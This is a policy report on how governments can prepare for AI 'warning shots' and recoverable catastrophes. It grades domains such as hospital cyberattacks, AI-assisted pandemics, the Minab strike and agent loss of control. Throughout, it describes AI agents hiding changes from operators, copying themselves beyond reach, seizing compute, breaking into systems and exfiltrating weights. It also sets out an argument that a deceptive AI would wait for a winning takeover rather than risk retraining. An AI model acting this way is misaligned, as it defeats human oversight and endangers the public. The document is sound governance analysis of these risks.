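# Preparing governments to act after an AI warning shot or recoverable catastrophe

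## What is an AI warning shot, and when is a catastrophe recoverable?

An AI warning shot is a visible event that makes a larger future danger from AI credible to decision-makers while there is still time to act. The event may be a disaster, a near miss or, under some definitions, a worrying test result. Measures against AI risk that look politically impossible in quiet times may become possible after such an event, at least for a while. A government that has not prepared will spend that time deciding which measures it wants.

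An invented case illustrates how the main terms relate. An electricity company runs its regional grid with an AI agent, a system that pursues a task over many steps using tools such as a browser or a command line. One January night the agent stops obeying the engineers and cuts power to a city of two million people. The engineers need three days to lock the agent out and restart the grid by hand. Sixty people die, most from cold or in hospitals whose generators fail. Investigators later find that the agent had been hiding changes from its operators for weeks, and that grid companies in eleven other countries use the same model.

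The blackout is a recoverable catastrophe because it does serious harm but leaves society and its institutions able to repair the damage and change course. It is also a warning shot because the eleven other grids are a reason to expect something worse. A storm could kill as many people without giving anyone such a reason.

If an engineer who happened to be working late had noticed what the agent was doing and disconnected it before the lights went out, this would have been a near miss. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but that somebody stopped or that failed by luck. The other eleven grids would face the same danger, but far fewer people would hear about it.

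In a worse version, the power is still on everywhere and nobody has died, but the model has spread copies of itself to machines that no one can find, and no government has a way to remove it. This world has passed the point of no return, after which no available action can prevent the larger catastrophe. Officials may not know when that point has passed, because the harm may not have appeared yet. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, in *The date of AI Takeover*, argues that this moment matters more than the day on which machines visibly run things, and that it could come years earlier. His own threshold is a little looser. It is the day when people who work to reduce AI risk can no longer reduce it by much. In one of his political examples, fairly weak AI systems earn so much money across the economy that nobody can overcome the opposition to slowing down. He adds that influence over the future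 might be lost gradually over several years, so the "point" is a simplification.

### Three senses of the term

Writers on AI use "warning shot" for an event that does actual harm, for a near miss, and for a demonstration or test result.

Most people probably picture a warning shot as an event that causes actual harm. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theoretic paper on the race to build highly capable AI, describes the common expectation of a limited disaster that would serve as a "Chernobyl moment". The wiki entry *Warning shot* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, defines the term much more narrowly, as a global catastrophe that raises concern about future catastrophes and so lowers existential risk. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) explains existential risk as the risk of a catastrophe from which humanity would be unable to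 recover. The invented blackout, with sixty dead in one city, would not qualify under the wiki entry's definition. The entry uses "warning sign" for anything that raises concern, even a persuasive book, but notes that people sometimes use the two terms as synonyms.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that calls for a halt to frontier AI development, includes near misses among the possible warning shots it lists in *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*. One example is an AI system caught copying its own weights, the numbers that make up the model, to somewhere outside its developer's control.

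Carlsmith (2022) counts test results as warning shots in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*. He uses the term for misaligned power-seeking by comparatively weak systems, meaning attempts to gain power that the designers did not intend, and he expects researchers to try to trigger such behaviour on purpose in contained environments. He would rather see this evidence early, while it can still affect research and decisions. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, goes further and asks how people could stage controlled scenarios that would convince others.

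Two people can therefore agree on every fact and still disagree on whether a warning shot has happened. For example, *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) cites experiments in which AI systems schemed, pretended to share their developers' aims and resisted shutdown. Someone who counts test results would say that warning shots have already happened, while someone who requires a global catastrophe would say that none has. Below, "warning shot" covers all three senses in discussions of what incidents might look like and whether they would come in time. In discussions of earlier disasters, emergency funding or new laws, it means actual harm, because most of the historical evidence concerns actual harm.

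### The narrow and the broad definition

Definitions also differ on what must cause a warning shot. The narrow definition requires a public display of misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues aims its developers or users did not intend, on a scale short of an existential catastrophe. The broad definition covers any event that draws attention to extreme future risk. Ryan Kidd's forum question *How will the world respond to “AI x-risk warning shots”* is close to the broad definition. It requires the event to widely signal the potential for existential risk without being an existential catastrophe in progress.

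Suppose that a terrorist group uses an AI model to help it make a pathogen, and three hundred people die. The broad definition includes this event because the deaths would make a far larger attack easy to imagine. The narrow definition excludes it because the model did what its users asked, so it wasn't misaligned in the narrow sense. Now suppose that a company's AI sales assistant threatens customers in public and the newspapers treat it as a joke. This is a real display of misalignment, so it meets the narrow definition, but it doesn't meet the broad one because it doesn't draw anyone's attention to an extreme risk.

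The broad definition is more useful for a government. After three hundred deaths, a parliament will want to act whether or not the model was misaligned, although the right remedy depends on whether it was.

Some definitions of a warning shot depend on how an event changes people's beliefs. Kokotajlo (2020), in *What are the most plausible AI safety warning shot scenarios*, asked for events that would change the minds of more than half of the relevant people who at the time dismissed existential risk from AI. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied that this was a high bar. He thought COVID-19 would probably not meet it as a warning about existential risk from pandemics, and that under such a definition there would likely never again be a warning shot for any existential risk. He expected smaller incidents, such as AI employees embezzling funds, and thought these would persuade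 most people that there was a serious problem.

To meet the working definition, an event only has to make the danger credible to decision-makers. Nobody can be certain at the time that an event qualifies, because that depends partly on how people react. Whether they react well depends on other conditions, such as how sudden the event is and whether people blame AI for it.

### What makes a catastrophe recoverable

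A catastrophe is recoverable if the harm stops or someone can stop it, institutions still function, and the danger the event reveals is not yet irreversible.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a study from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, sorts scenarios by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and by persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). Interrupting the harm means stopping it from continuing, which doesn't require repairing the damage already done. The study places "bounded" loss of control, in which the damage is great but people can still contain it, perhaps at great cost, between a "deviation" that is easy to contain and human extinction.

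Recoverable catastrophes belong in that middle band, which is very wide. It begins at about $1.4 billion of economic damage, a threshold that Stix and colleagues took from a US government risk assessment and adjusted for inflation. In 130 works, they found only 12 scenarios detailed enough to estimate the damage. The least damaging scenario came to $30 billion, more than twenty times the threshold, and four of the twelve ended in human extinction.

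Stix and colleagues used the same estimate of economic damage for severity and for persistence, so their graph can't show a scenario that does little economic damage but can't be stopped, or one that does enormous damage but ends within a week. This is a weakness here because a government would most want to tell those two cases apart.

Harm that has stopped may also start again. Gruetzemacher separates containment, which stops an incident by restricting the data centres, networks or power that an AI system depends on, from "threat neutralization", which removes the threat before anyone relaxes those restrictions. Without neutralization, lifting the restrictions brings back the conditions in which the incident began. The invented city gets its power back after three days, but the harm counts as stopped only when the engineers know that no copy of the agent is still running.

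It is harder to say when institutions still function. Gruetzemacher would judge a recovery by continuity of governance as well as by speed. A rough test might be whether the legislature can meet, the treasury can make payments and companies still obey a regulator's orders. This is a stricter standard than the survival of civilisation. The wiki entry *Existential catastrophe* calls a collapse existential only if it is both global and irreversible. A worldwide collapse that people reversed after generations would therefore not be existential, even though no government would have been there to respond to it.

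A severe pandemic is a good test of the remaining condition. Suppose that the terrorists' pathogen spreads around the world. COVID-19 caused between 15 and 35 million extra deaths, according to MIRI's *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*, and societies came through it with their parliaments and courts in place. They might well come through a worse outbreak too. But the paper argues that society could be so burdened by managing the harm that it loses its chance to govern AI, while frontier development continues at much the same pace. The world would then pass the point of no return for the danger the pandemic had revealed while still recovering from the pandemic itself.

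MIRI argues from plausibility and gives no estimate of how much a pandemic would slow AI developers, whose staff would also fall ill and whose chips depend on long supply chains. The aftermath of COVID-19 gives the argument some support, since societies did surprisingly little to protect themselves against the next pandemic, although they could have stockpiled protective equipment or monitored wastewater. The forum post *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* raises a related concern, that a very large incident may require AI systems that can already replicate and adapt in the wild, and so may come too late.

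A government should ask exactly what it has recovered from, and what staff, money and attention it has left for the danger that remains. A country can survive a pandemic without a good answer to either question.

### Frontier models, agents, misuse and loss of control

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a report from the World Internet Conference, an international body in Beijing, uses the wider term "frontier AI", which includes specialised models and the agents that people build on them. The report sets no fixed threshold of size or computing power, because the frontier changes over time. A government that uses the term in an emergency order will have to say who decides which models it covers.

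The report also notes that an AI agent carries out tasks with relatively little human intervention. It can cause harm directly, before anyone has read its planned actions, whereas a chatbot's bad advice does harm only when a person follows it.

Misuse is harm done by people who use an AI system for a harmful purpose. Loss of control is when human oversight fails to constrain an AI system that acts on its own. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts misuse under "malicious use" and loss of control under "malfunctions". The invented blackout is loss of control. If a criminal gang had directed the agent to cut the power, it would have been misuse, and the police could have pursued the gang.

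This definition of loss of control follows Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a study from the research organisation RAND. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) is stricter. It requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control", so the engineers who regained control of their grid in three days may never have lost it under that definition. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers is looser, requiring only that humans lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Stix and colleagues point out that it could already cover a coding system that wiped a company's database against explicit instructions. RAND's definition suits the study of warning shots better than the Singapore one, which excludes most of the incidents from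 which a society could recover and learn.

Loss of control can also happen without any incident. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) repeats a distinction from the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report. In active loss of control, AI systems circumvent or oppose human oversight. In passive loss of control, people hand over important decisions because of competitive pressure or because they trust the systems. If control is lost passively, a government that waits for a warning shot may never get one.

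### What a government has to do afterwards

After a warning shot, a government needs to learn what happened, obtain money and legal power, and choose which measures to take. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) lists similar capacities, which it calls situational awareness, policy agility and incident response.

In the invented case, learning what happened means establishing whether the agent caused the blackout, whether anyone directed it, and where else the same model is running. The energy ministry then needs engineers it has no budget to hire, and it may need a new power to order private companies to disconnect a product they have paid for. Finally, it has to choose a response. Disconnecting the model from every grid at once might cause more blackouts, and a new inspection regime could take two years to find its first fault.

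Few governments seem ready even to establish the facts of an incident. The World Internet Conference examined public information on 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. In a discussion of recent failures to contain AI agents, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, said that voluntary reports from AI companies had proven insufficient. He called for mandatory reporting, the ability to investigate serious incidents and a defined government response to be in place before the next major incident.

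Governments' legal power to shut down dangerous AI systems is already under discussion. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) notes in *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* that an OpenAI agent infiltrated the data portal of Australia's universal healthcare system, and that a bipartisan US bill in the summer of 2026 raised the possibility of the government intervening to shut down such systems.

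The three tasks compete for the same weeks. A careful investigation takes months, but the political willingness to spend and legislate may fade sooner. If a ministry waits for the final report on the blackout, parliament may have moved on to other issues.

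## What might a warning shot look like in different domains?

A warning shot could be a grid blackout, a pandemic, a mistaken missile strike, a market crash or a leaked test result. These events would differ in who notices them first, how easily people could connect them to AI, and what voters would demand afterwards. MIRI's *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*, published on the discussion site LessWrong in 2026, sets out eight criteria for an event that leads to effective action and grades several kinds of event as "pass", "uncertain" or "fail".

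### The eight criteria

MIRI wants an event to be:

1. likely, in the sense that it is plausible given what people know now;
2. timely, so that it happens while an effective response is still possible;
3. visceral, so that people notice it and it makes an impression on them;
4. sudden, so that a society experiences it as a single moment;
5. unexpected to the people who need to change their minds;
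6. attributed to AI, so that it is hard to deny that progress in AI played a real part;
7. a cause of backlash, meaning hostility to further AI development;
8. one for which a response is available, with a well-formed policy and well-placed people who already support it.

An event can be both "likely" and "unexpected" if different people are judging it. Security specialists may think an attack on a water system quite likely, while most members of a parliament have never considered it. Suddenness matters because people get used to gradual change, which MIRI calls "frog boiling". Each step is only slightly worse than the last, so no single step causes alarm.

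The attribution criterion concerns whether people believe AI was responsible, and MIRI says it is not critical that AI actually was. But a government needs to identify the true cause, because if it blames AI for a failure that had another cause, it may pass a law that leaves the real fault in place.

The backlash criterion follows from what MIRI wants. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, another MIRI publication, calls for an "Off Switch" (the technical, legal and institutional means to stop frontier AI development worldwide) and then for a halt that might last decades. By that standard, an event fails as a warning shot if people respond by building better defences and AI development carries on as before, though a government that wants better defences would call that response a success.

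Much of this disagreement depends on whether defences can keep up. MIRI is pessimistic, partly because biological weapons seem much easier to make than to defend against. If that is right, a government that spends everything on defence will fall behind. Otherwise, there is less need for the public to turn against AI development. Below, "backlash" still has MIRI's meaning, but a low backlash score doesn't mean a government could do nothing useful.

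MIRI leaves the eighth criterion out of its grading because it depends little on the kind of event. It is also the one a government can do most about in advance.

### A cyberattack on essential services

Suppose a gang of nine criminals uses AI agents to attack forty hospitals on the same Friday morning. Nurses can't open patient records, ambulances drive to hospitals an hour away, and surgeons postpone operations for a week. Eleven patients die who would probably have lived otherwise. Hospital staff notice within minutes, and the national cybersecurity agency realises the attacks are connected when the fourth or fifth hospital calls.

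US agencies warned about attacks of this general kind throughout the second half of 2026. In August, the National Security Agency, the FBI and others described an "active threat" to industrial controllers in the energy, water and farming industries, as Greig (2026) reported in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*. The attackers were using AI-written code but, according to the advisory, were still finding targets and building their capability.

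In November the FBI warned about a freely available tool that lets people with little technical skill automate much of an intrusion. Some attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. One campaign stole the personal data of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions, according to IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks*. The tool's original download page disappeared in October, but copies kept circulating.

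On 30 November the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US civilian cyber-defence agency, said it had responded to numerous incidents involving such tools at federal agencies, state and local governments and infrastructure operators. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* points out that CISA gave no number and did not name the federal agencies affected. According to CISA, the tools have made attacks faster and more numerous but have not changed attackers' methods or the weaknesses they exploit.

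In November 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported an espionage campaign in which attackers used its coding agent. The agent carried out most of the operation on its own, and Anthropic only partially disrupted the campaign. MIRI concludes that attackers will need fewer people and less expertise as these systems improve. The campaign was a weak warning shot for the general public, though, because espionage rarely interrupts people's daily lives.

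MIRI compares three older attacks, none of which involved AI agents, to show what the public notices. In 2021 criminals broke into the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which carries petrol and jet fuel to the southeastern United States. They never touched the pipeline's controls and damaged nothing physical, but the company stopped pumping as a precaution and paid a $4.4 million ransom. Drivers queued for petrol, prices jumped and the White House got involved. MIRI calls it arguably the most widely felt cyber event in US history.

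In 2015, by contrast, attackers cut the power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours. A year later, another attack briefly took a substation near Kyiv offline, although the attackers had meant to do longer-lasting damage. Both attacks were more sophisticated and more destructive but made little lasting impression outside the security community.

MIRI concludes that disruption to everyday life matters more than technical sophistication or physical damage. That is probably true, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of disruption, because the Ukrainian outages disrupted everyday life too. They were also shorter, and they happened in a country that most foreign audiences weren't watching closely. A government should therefore expect its citizens to react to a domestic incident, and shouldn't count on a foreign one to persuade them.

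Attribution is easier here than in most domains. After a breach of nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026, the speed at which new code appeared showed that the attackers had used AI, and in the espionage case the developer itself identified the misuse. But MIRI notes that nobody has confirmed whether AI contributed to a cyberattack that disrupted water utilities in Minnesota in July 2026.

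MIRI also thinks the next attack on critical infrastructure will almost certainly use AI in some way. If so, knowing that attackers used AI will soon explain very little about an attack. Investigators of the hospital attack would need to ask whether nine people could have attacked forty hospitals without AI.

The response would probably be defensive. CISA told organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet, improve detection and rehearse their response plans. A day later the FBI's director publicised a six-step programme for keeping essential services running, as Zurier (2026) reported in *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks*. John Harmon of the security company Elastic told MeriTalk that defenders must automate because attackers are doing so. Anthropic had similarly argued after the espionage campaign that the abilities that made Claude useful to attackers also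 made it crucial for defence.

MIRI expects the argument for AI-aided defence to deflect most of the backlash, at least until disruption becomes so frequent that people stop believing in that defence. If a hostile state carried out an attack, the public would probably blame that state and pay little attention to the technology.

### An AI-assisted pandemic

The first people to notice an AI-assisted pandemic would have no reason to suspect that AI was involved. In one scenario, doctors in two port cities report an unfamiliar and severe pneumonia in March, and by June it has reached sixty countries. A small extremist group made the pathogen with help from an AI model, which solved problems its members could not. Staff at hospitals and public health laboratories see only a new disease, so nobody calls the ministry responsible for AI.

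MIRI considers such an event already plausible. Frontier systems have shown that they can enable more people to do dangerous work with pathogens, developers' safeguards are imperfect, and nobody can reliably safeguard a model once anyone can download and run it. This evidence concerns what the systems could help people do and doesn't show that anyone has used them to cause an outbreak.

A pandemic would easily be visceral, sudden and unexpected. It is less certain to be timely, because managing it could use up the capacity that a government needs for AI. MIRI has larger doubts about whether people could attribute the pandemic to AI. Scientists may never learn where the pathogen came from, since they still haven't settled the origin of COVID-19 or the geographic origin of the 1918 flu. Even if they find the source, the pathogen may carry no sign that AI helped to design it.

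The developer's records might settle the matter, but only if several conditions hold. The developer must have kept the conversation, which may depend on its safety systems having flagged it as dangerous. If those systems failed to stop the misuse, they may also have failed to flag it. The developer must be willing to hand over embarrassing evidence. Investigators must connect the conversation to the outbreak, although the group may have spread its questions over several accounts and models. A competent group would also avoid a closely monitored model.

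MIRI gives little weight to ordinary police work. A terrorist group might claim responsibility, a member might confess, or detectives might seize a laptop that still holds the group's conversations with an AI. Any of these could establish the role of AI faster than studying the pathogen would. Attribution would be easiest if police stopped the plot before anyone fell ill, because they would then have the suspects and their computers in custody. MIRI lists a foiled attack among its other possible warning shots, but it would make a much weaker impression than a pandemic.

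If AI's role stays unclear, the deaths may do little to change policy. Elmore argues in *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* that most candidate warning shots will be confusing in this way, and that people will worry less when they next hear of a similar case because it will sound familiar.

Even a pandemic clearly linked to AI might not turn people against AI development. Doctors would probably be using AI to look for treatments, and governments would want more of it to detect new diseases. *Will there be warning shots?*, a companion page to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that argues against building superintelligence, describes a scenario in which AI companies say that the real problem was bad people and that the companies must hurry to build a better AI for pandemic defence.

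A health ministry has less reason than MIRI to be disappointed with that outcome. Measures such as cleaner indoor air would reduce deaths in the next pandemic whether or not AI helped cause this one, but they would not stop another group from using the same model.

### Military and police use

On 28 February 2026, at the start of the US war with Iran, two American missiles hit an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation blamed outdated intelligence, rushed planning, cuts to the staff who protect civilians, and too much reliance on AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

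An intelligence analyst noticed in 2019 that the site was changing, but the note went into a tool with no link to the official target database (The Decoder, *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*). Some military staff expected the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting and planning software, to warn them about old or inconsistent information (Hindustan Times, *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*). Palantir says it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The available reporting does not establish that AI decided to attack the school, and the regional commander says humans made the final decisions (The New Indian Express, *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*).

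Far more people died at Minab than in the invented blackout, but AI was one of several causes, so people who want to defend its use can point to the others. The military also controlled the evidence. Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible, but by late September the US government had still not publicly accepted responsibility or released the full investigation.

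Part of the response was to use more AI. Palantir built new tools to recheck the intelligence behind targets. Some targeting experts hoped that automated comparison with public maps would catch similar errors, and the Pentagon announced an initiative on AI agents. These checks might well save lives, but MIRI would not count them as backlash.

A near miss from the same war stayed out of the news for months. In the spring of 2026, an intelligence report falsely claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme, according to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* reports that an analyst had asked a chatbot to interpret information about the cargo, then used AI again to format the answer as a standard intelligence report. Troops were preparing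 to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials realised the mistake, according to The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report*. The public found out in September, and only because people who knew about the incident talked to journalists.

MIRI expects secrecy of this kind to weaken any warning from military command systems. It also thinks the armed forces have already become accustomed to AI through the slow introduction of Maven, which began development in 2017 and now has about 80,000 US users. Better drone software could be more of a shock. If a single upgraded drone beat ten ordinary ones, defence officials would certainly notice, but would probably want to buy it.

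Armed police robots might affect the public more. Suppose a city sends robots to a demonstration and one fires on the crowd. Hundreds of people film it, so nobody can keep it secret. MIRI thinks such footage would be visceral, but expects people to blame the police department or the manufacturer rather than AI development in general. It notes that when police dropped tear gas from drones in 2018 and 2024, they caused regional outrage but no lasting effect. The public may even welcome robots in war, since Ukraine's General Staff credits them with reducing casualties by up to 30%.

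Near misses in policing already happen on a small scale. In October 2025 an AI gun detector at a high school in Baltimore County, Maryland, mistook a bag of crisps for a weapon. Staff cancelled the alert within about two minutes, but armed police still came, according to a company blog, Bureau of AI's *Canceled AI Gun Alert Still Brought Armed Police*. Four students allege in a lawsuit that officers handcuffed and searched them. An official review found that the school had failed in how it delegated authority and that the head teacher had apparently never been trained on the tool. The obvious remedy is better training and clearer procedures, and few people would connect the incident with catastrophic risk.

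### Loss of control of AI agents

MIRI hasn't applied its criteria to AI systems that escape human control, and leaves that for future research. The judgements below are this report's own, based on those criteria, and MIRI might disagree with them.

Suppose a travel company uses an AI agent to run its booking system, and the agent starts acquiring money and computing power without authorisation. When the company switches it off, copies on other companies' servers keep running and lock thirty airlines out of their bookings. Two hundred thousand passengers are stuck for four days before engineers remove the last copy they can find.

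A fraud clerk at a cloud computing company might be the first to notice, from a strange bill three weeks before the airports filled up. The AI developer's monitoring team might also see something. Both companies have a commercial reason to deal with it quietly, so a government without mandatory reporting would probably not find out until the disruption began.

Such an event is likely in MIRI's sense, particularly since OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. It is doubtful that it would be timely, because an agent that can survive outside its developer's control may also be impossible to remove. The stranded passengers would make it visceral and sudden. If the fraud clerk had stopped it, it would have been neither, and hardly anyone would have heard of it. Each incident of this kind also makes the next one less surprising.

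Investigators could easily establish that AI was involved, since the agent itself locked the airlines out, but they would have more trouble showing that nobody had told it to. If an employee had secretly instructed the agent to steal computing power, the incident would be misuse, and the public would have someone to blame. Investigators would need the agent's full instructions and a record of its actions, and the developer or the travel company would hold most of that evidence.

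This domain seems the most likely to produce the backlash that MIRI wants. There may be no terrorist or foreign state to blame, and "use more agents" would be a less convincing answer than after a cyberattack. Governments could respond by giving themselves powers to shut systems down, requiring incident reports and limiting what agents may do without supervision.

Two things could prevent this. The developer could present the event as a fault in one product and say the fault had been fixed. The thirty airlines might also depend so heavily on the same model that they would oppose switching it off. The government might then accept a software update instead of a restriction.

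### A financial or labour-market shock

MIRI also doesn't settle whether economic events would count as warning shots, although it lists a stock market crash and mass job loss as possible examples. These judgements are also independent of MIRI's.

A stock market crash could begin when trading agents built on the same model at six investment firms take a false news report as true and start selling. Share prices fall by 15% in forty minutes. The exchange's staff notice almost at once and halt trading. Prices recover by the end of the week, but two pension funds have already had to sell at the lowest prices.

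A market crash caused by AI trading systems would be sudden, and frightening for anyone with savings, though a failure that stopped card payments would probably affect more people's daily lives. After a crash, the exchange would have a record of every order, so investigators could find out which firms sold first. Showing why they sold would be harder, because markets also crash without AI and human traders would have joined in the selling.

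A stock market crash would lead to calls for familiar measures such as longer trading halts and limits on automated trading. These could work well without addressing the larger danger that many copies of one model can make the same mistake at the same moment. Hospitals and power grids might have the same weakness, but someone would have to point this out because people wouldn't make the connection from a market crash.

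Job losses are much less sudden. MIRI gives the example of a world in which most people, especially the young and recent graduates, are unemployed or underemployed. The first signs might appear over many months in unemployment records, and economists would argue about whether AI, interest rates or weak demand was to blame. If a bank dismissed 30,000 employees in one morning and said AI would do their work, the warning would be clearer, though employers may also attribute to AI cuts they would have made anyway.

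Mass unemployment could cause more hostility to AI than any other event in this section, because it would affect so many voters. Most of them would want their incomes back, and a government could respond with retraining, new taxes or protection against dismissal. None of these measures would make it harder to build a pathogen or easier to stop an AI agent. Under the working definition, job losses would count as a warning shot only if they also made a larger danger credible, and on their own they probably wouldn't. They might still bring voters into a coalition for slower AI development.

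### An alarming test result or a whistleblower

A warning could also come before anyone is hurt. In November 2026, Carey (2026) reported in *GAO* that four major chatbots had generated plans for mass-casualty and power-grid attacks in tests by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress. A senator planned a hearing for January. The article, written for a firefighters' website, considers what fire and ambulance crews should train for.

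AI's involvement is clear in a test like this, so the argument is about what the result means. A written plan doesn't show whether a person could carry it out, and developers can also say that the test was artificial. For example, Anthropic has reported that Claude sometimes tried to steal its own weights in one experiment, but the setting was contrived and made the theft unrealistically easy.

Audiences will also disagree about which test results are frightening. An AI safety researcher may be alarmed by a model that tries to copy itself. A defence official may see the same result as a fault that the company caught and corrected, and worry far more about a model that can hack into a power station. A test is likely to have more effect if officials have said beforehand which result would make them act.

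A warning shot that comes from a whistleblower might be harder to ignore. Suppose an engineer gives a parliamentary committee internal messages showing that her employer hid a failed safety test and released the model anyway. Her colleagues were the first to know, months earlier. The committee has to check that the messages are genuine and find someone independent to repeat the test. It could then propose compulsory testing, legal protection for whistleblowers and penalties for hiding results.

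Hostility to AI development as a whole is less certain, because people can easily blame the employer. Warnings from insiders also meet a standard objection about competition with China. More than 1,300 AI workers have called for the United States to slow development, but people inside the Trump administration and elsewhere fear losing a lead over China that they put at about six months, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

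Tests and disclosures are weakest on the visceral criterion. A steady series of them may produce the frog boiling that MIRI describes. But they harm nobody and can arrive early, so a government has good reason to use them fully.

### The domains compared

The table applies the eight criteria to each domain. The entries for cyberattacks, pandemics and military or police use draw on MIRI's reasoning and the cases from 2026. The entries for the other domains, and the entire last column, are this report's own application of the criteria. "Backlash" means hostility to AI development, and "Response available" covers any workable response that already exists, including a defensive one.

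| Domain | Likely | Timely | Visceral | Sudden | Unexpected | Attributed to AI | Backlash | Response available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack on essential services | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unsure | Unsure | Yes | Unsure | Yes |
| AI-assisted pandemic | Yes | Unsure | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Military and police use | Yes | Yes | Unsure | No | Unsure | Unsure | No | Unsure |
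| Loss of control of agents | Yes | Unsure | Unsure | Unsure | Unsure | Yes | Yes | Unsure |
| Market crash | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unsure | Unsure | No | Yes |
| Mass job loss | Unsure | Unsure | Yes | No | No | Unsure | Yes | Unsure |
| Test result or whistleblower | Yes | Yes | No | Unsure | Unsure | Yes | Unsure | Unsure |

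## Would a warning shot come early enough and be recognised?

Small warning shots from AI are very likely, and some have arguably happened already. It is much less certain that an AI system able to take control from humans would first try and fail, or that people would understand what a smaller incident meant. Governments have little influence over how the most capable systems will behave, but they can do a lot to help people recognise an incident.

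### Reasons to expect a warning

AI systems have uneven abilities. A model may write excellent code and still misjudge whether anyone is watching what it does with that code. Such a model could hack into a bank but leave obvious traces in the logs and get caught the same day.

Companies also run many agents at once, for different customers and with different instructions. If ten thousand agents each had a 1 in 5,000 chance of attempting something reckless this year, and they acted independently, the chance that at least one would try is about 86%. With more agents, that chance would be higher.

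Weak AI systems will probably also fail in public before strong ones succeed. People know that humans deceive each other partly because so many bad liars get caught, and they might learn that AI systems can deceive them by seeing clumsy attempts exposed.

In an online discussion held when GPT-3 was new, one participant put rough numbers on these expectations. They gave a 95% chance of minor incidents that do some damage, such as an AI assistant lying to its user about what it can do, and 90% for something comparable to a crime, such as an AI embezzling money from the company it runs. They gave 60% for a major incident, such as an AI blowing up a building while hiding its plans from everyone, and 20% for an AI trying to take over the world and failing. These guesses assumed that AI would improve without sudden jumps and that nobody would have solved the underlying problem first.

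### Why a capable system might give no warning

Kokotajlo argued in the same discussion that the first takeover attempt would probably succeed. The discussion was about a "homogeneous takeoff", in which most of the world's powerful AI systems are copies or close relatives of one model.

He separates a system's ability to take over the world from its ability to deceive people and its ability to judge whether a takeover would work. All three might improve gradually. But if a system becomes good at deception and at judging its chances before it is strong enough to win, it will keep quiet until it is strong enough. He compares this to a ship's crew planning a mutiny. The captain may see no failed mutinies beforehand, because the sailors wait until enough of them have joined.

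This argument assumes the system can judge its chances accurately, which is difficult when nobody has ever done what it is planning. It would have to predict how armies, companies and other AI systems would react. People who plan coups sometimes get this wrong, even though they have earlier coups to study. An AI system could also wait longer than necessary out of caution, which would produce no warning.

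The argument also assumes that a system loses little by waiting. Developers retrain and replace their models often, so a system that expects to lose its aims in the next update might prefer a 5% chance of success now to no chance later. This premise seems the weakest, unless the system expects its successors to want the same things.

Finally, the other systems have to keep quiet too, because one agent that acts too early could expose the rest. Kokotajlo's opponent expected AI systems to be quite varied, and Kokotajlo found that plausible. But if most agents are copies of one model, they may all make the same judgement, and the 86% figure in the example above no longer applies.

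Even if every premise holds, the argument rules out only failed takeovers. Kokotajlo thought smaller incidents might well happen in time, but he expected them to make institutions only moderately more careful. His opponent expected a major increase in caution. For a government, this disagreement matters more than the one about mutinies, because small incidents are the kind it is most likely to face.

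The companion page to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is more pessimistic, arguing that a superintelligence would not make a clumsy mistake that lets people stop it at the last moment, so any clear disaster will almost certainly come from a much weaker system. People may then fix whatever was wrong with that system and carry on. Danger also may not grow in proportion to ability, so there may be no stage at which systems behave in an unmistakably alarming way and are still easy to control.

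### What the agent incidents of 2026 add

Two incidents in 2026 support the case for expecting small warnings. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and another OpenAI agent got into the data portal of Australia's healthcare system. People discovered both intrusions, so a system can be skilled enough to break into a real organisation but not skilled or careful enough to go undetected, as we would expect if abilities are uneven.

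The incidents are much weaker evidence about takeovers. Breaking into one company is a long way from trying to overpower humanity, so Kokotajlo's main claim still stands. The public also hears only about agents that somebody caught. An agent that judged its chances accurately and decided to wait would leave nothing to report, so even a hundred discovered break-ins wouldn't show that no system was waiting.

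This evidence weakens the view that AI systems will behave perfectly until they can win, because at least some agents act before then. Whether the most capable systems will do the same is still an open question, and a government shouldn't plan on it.

### Early failures are easy to dismiss

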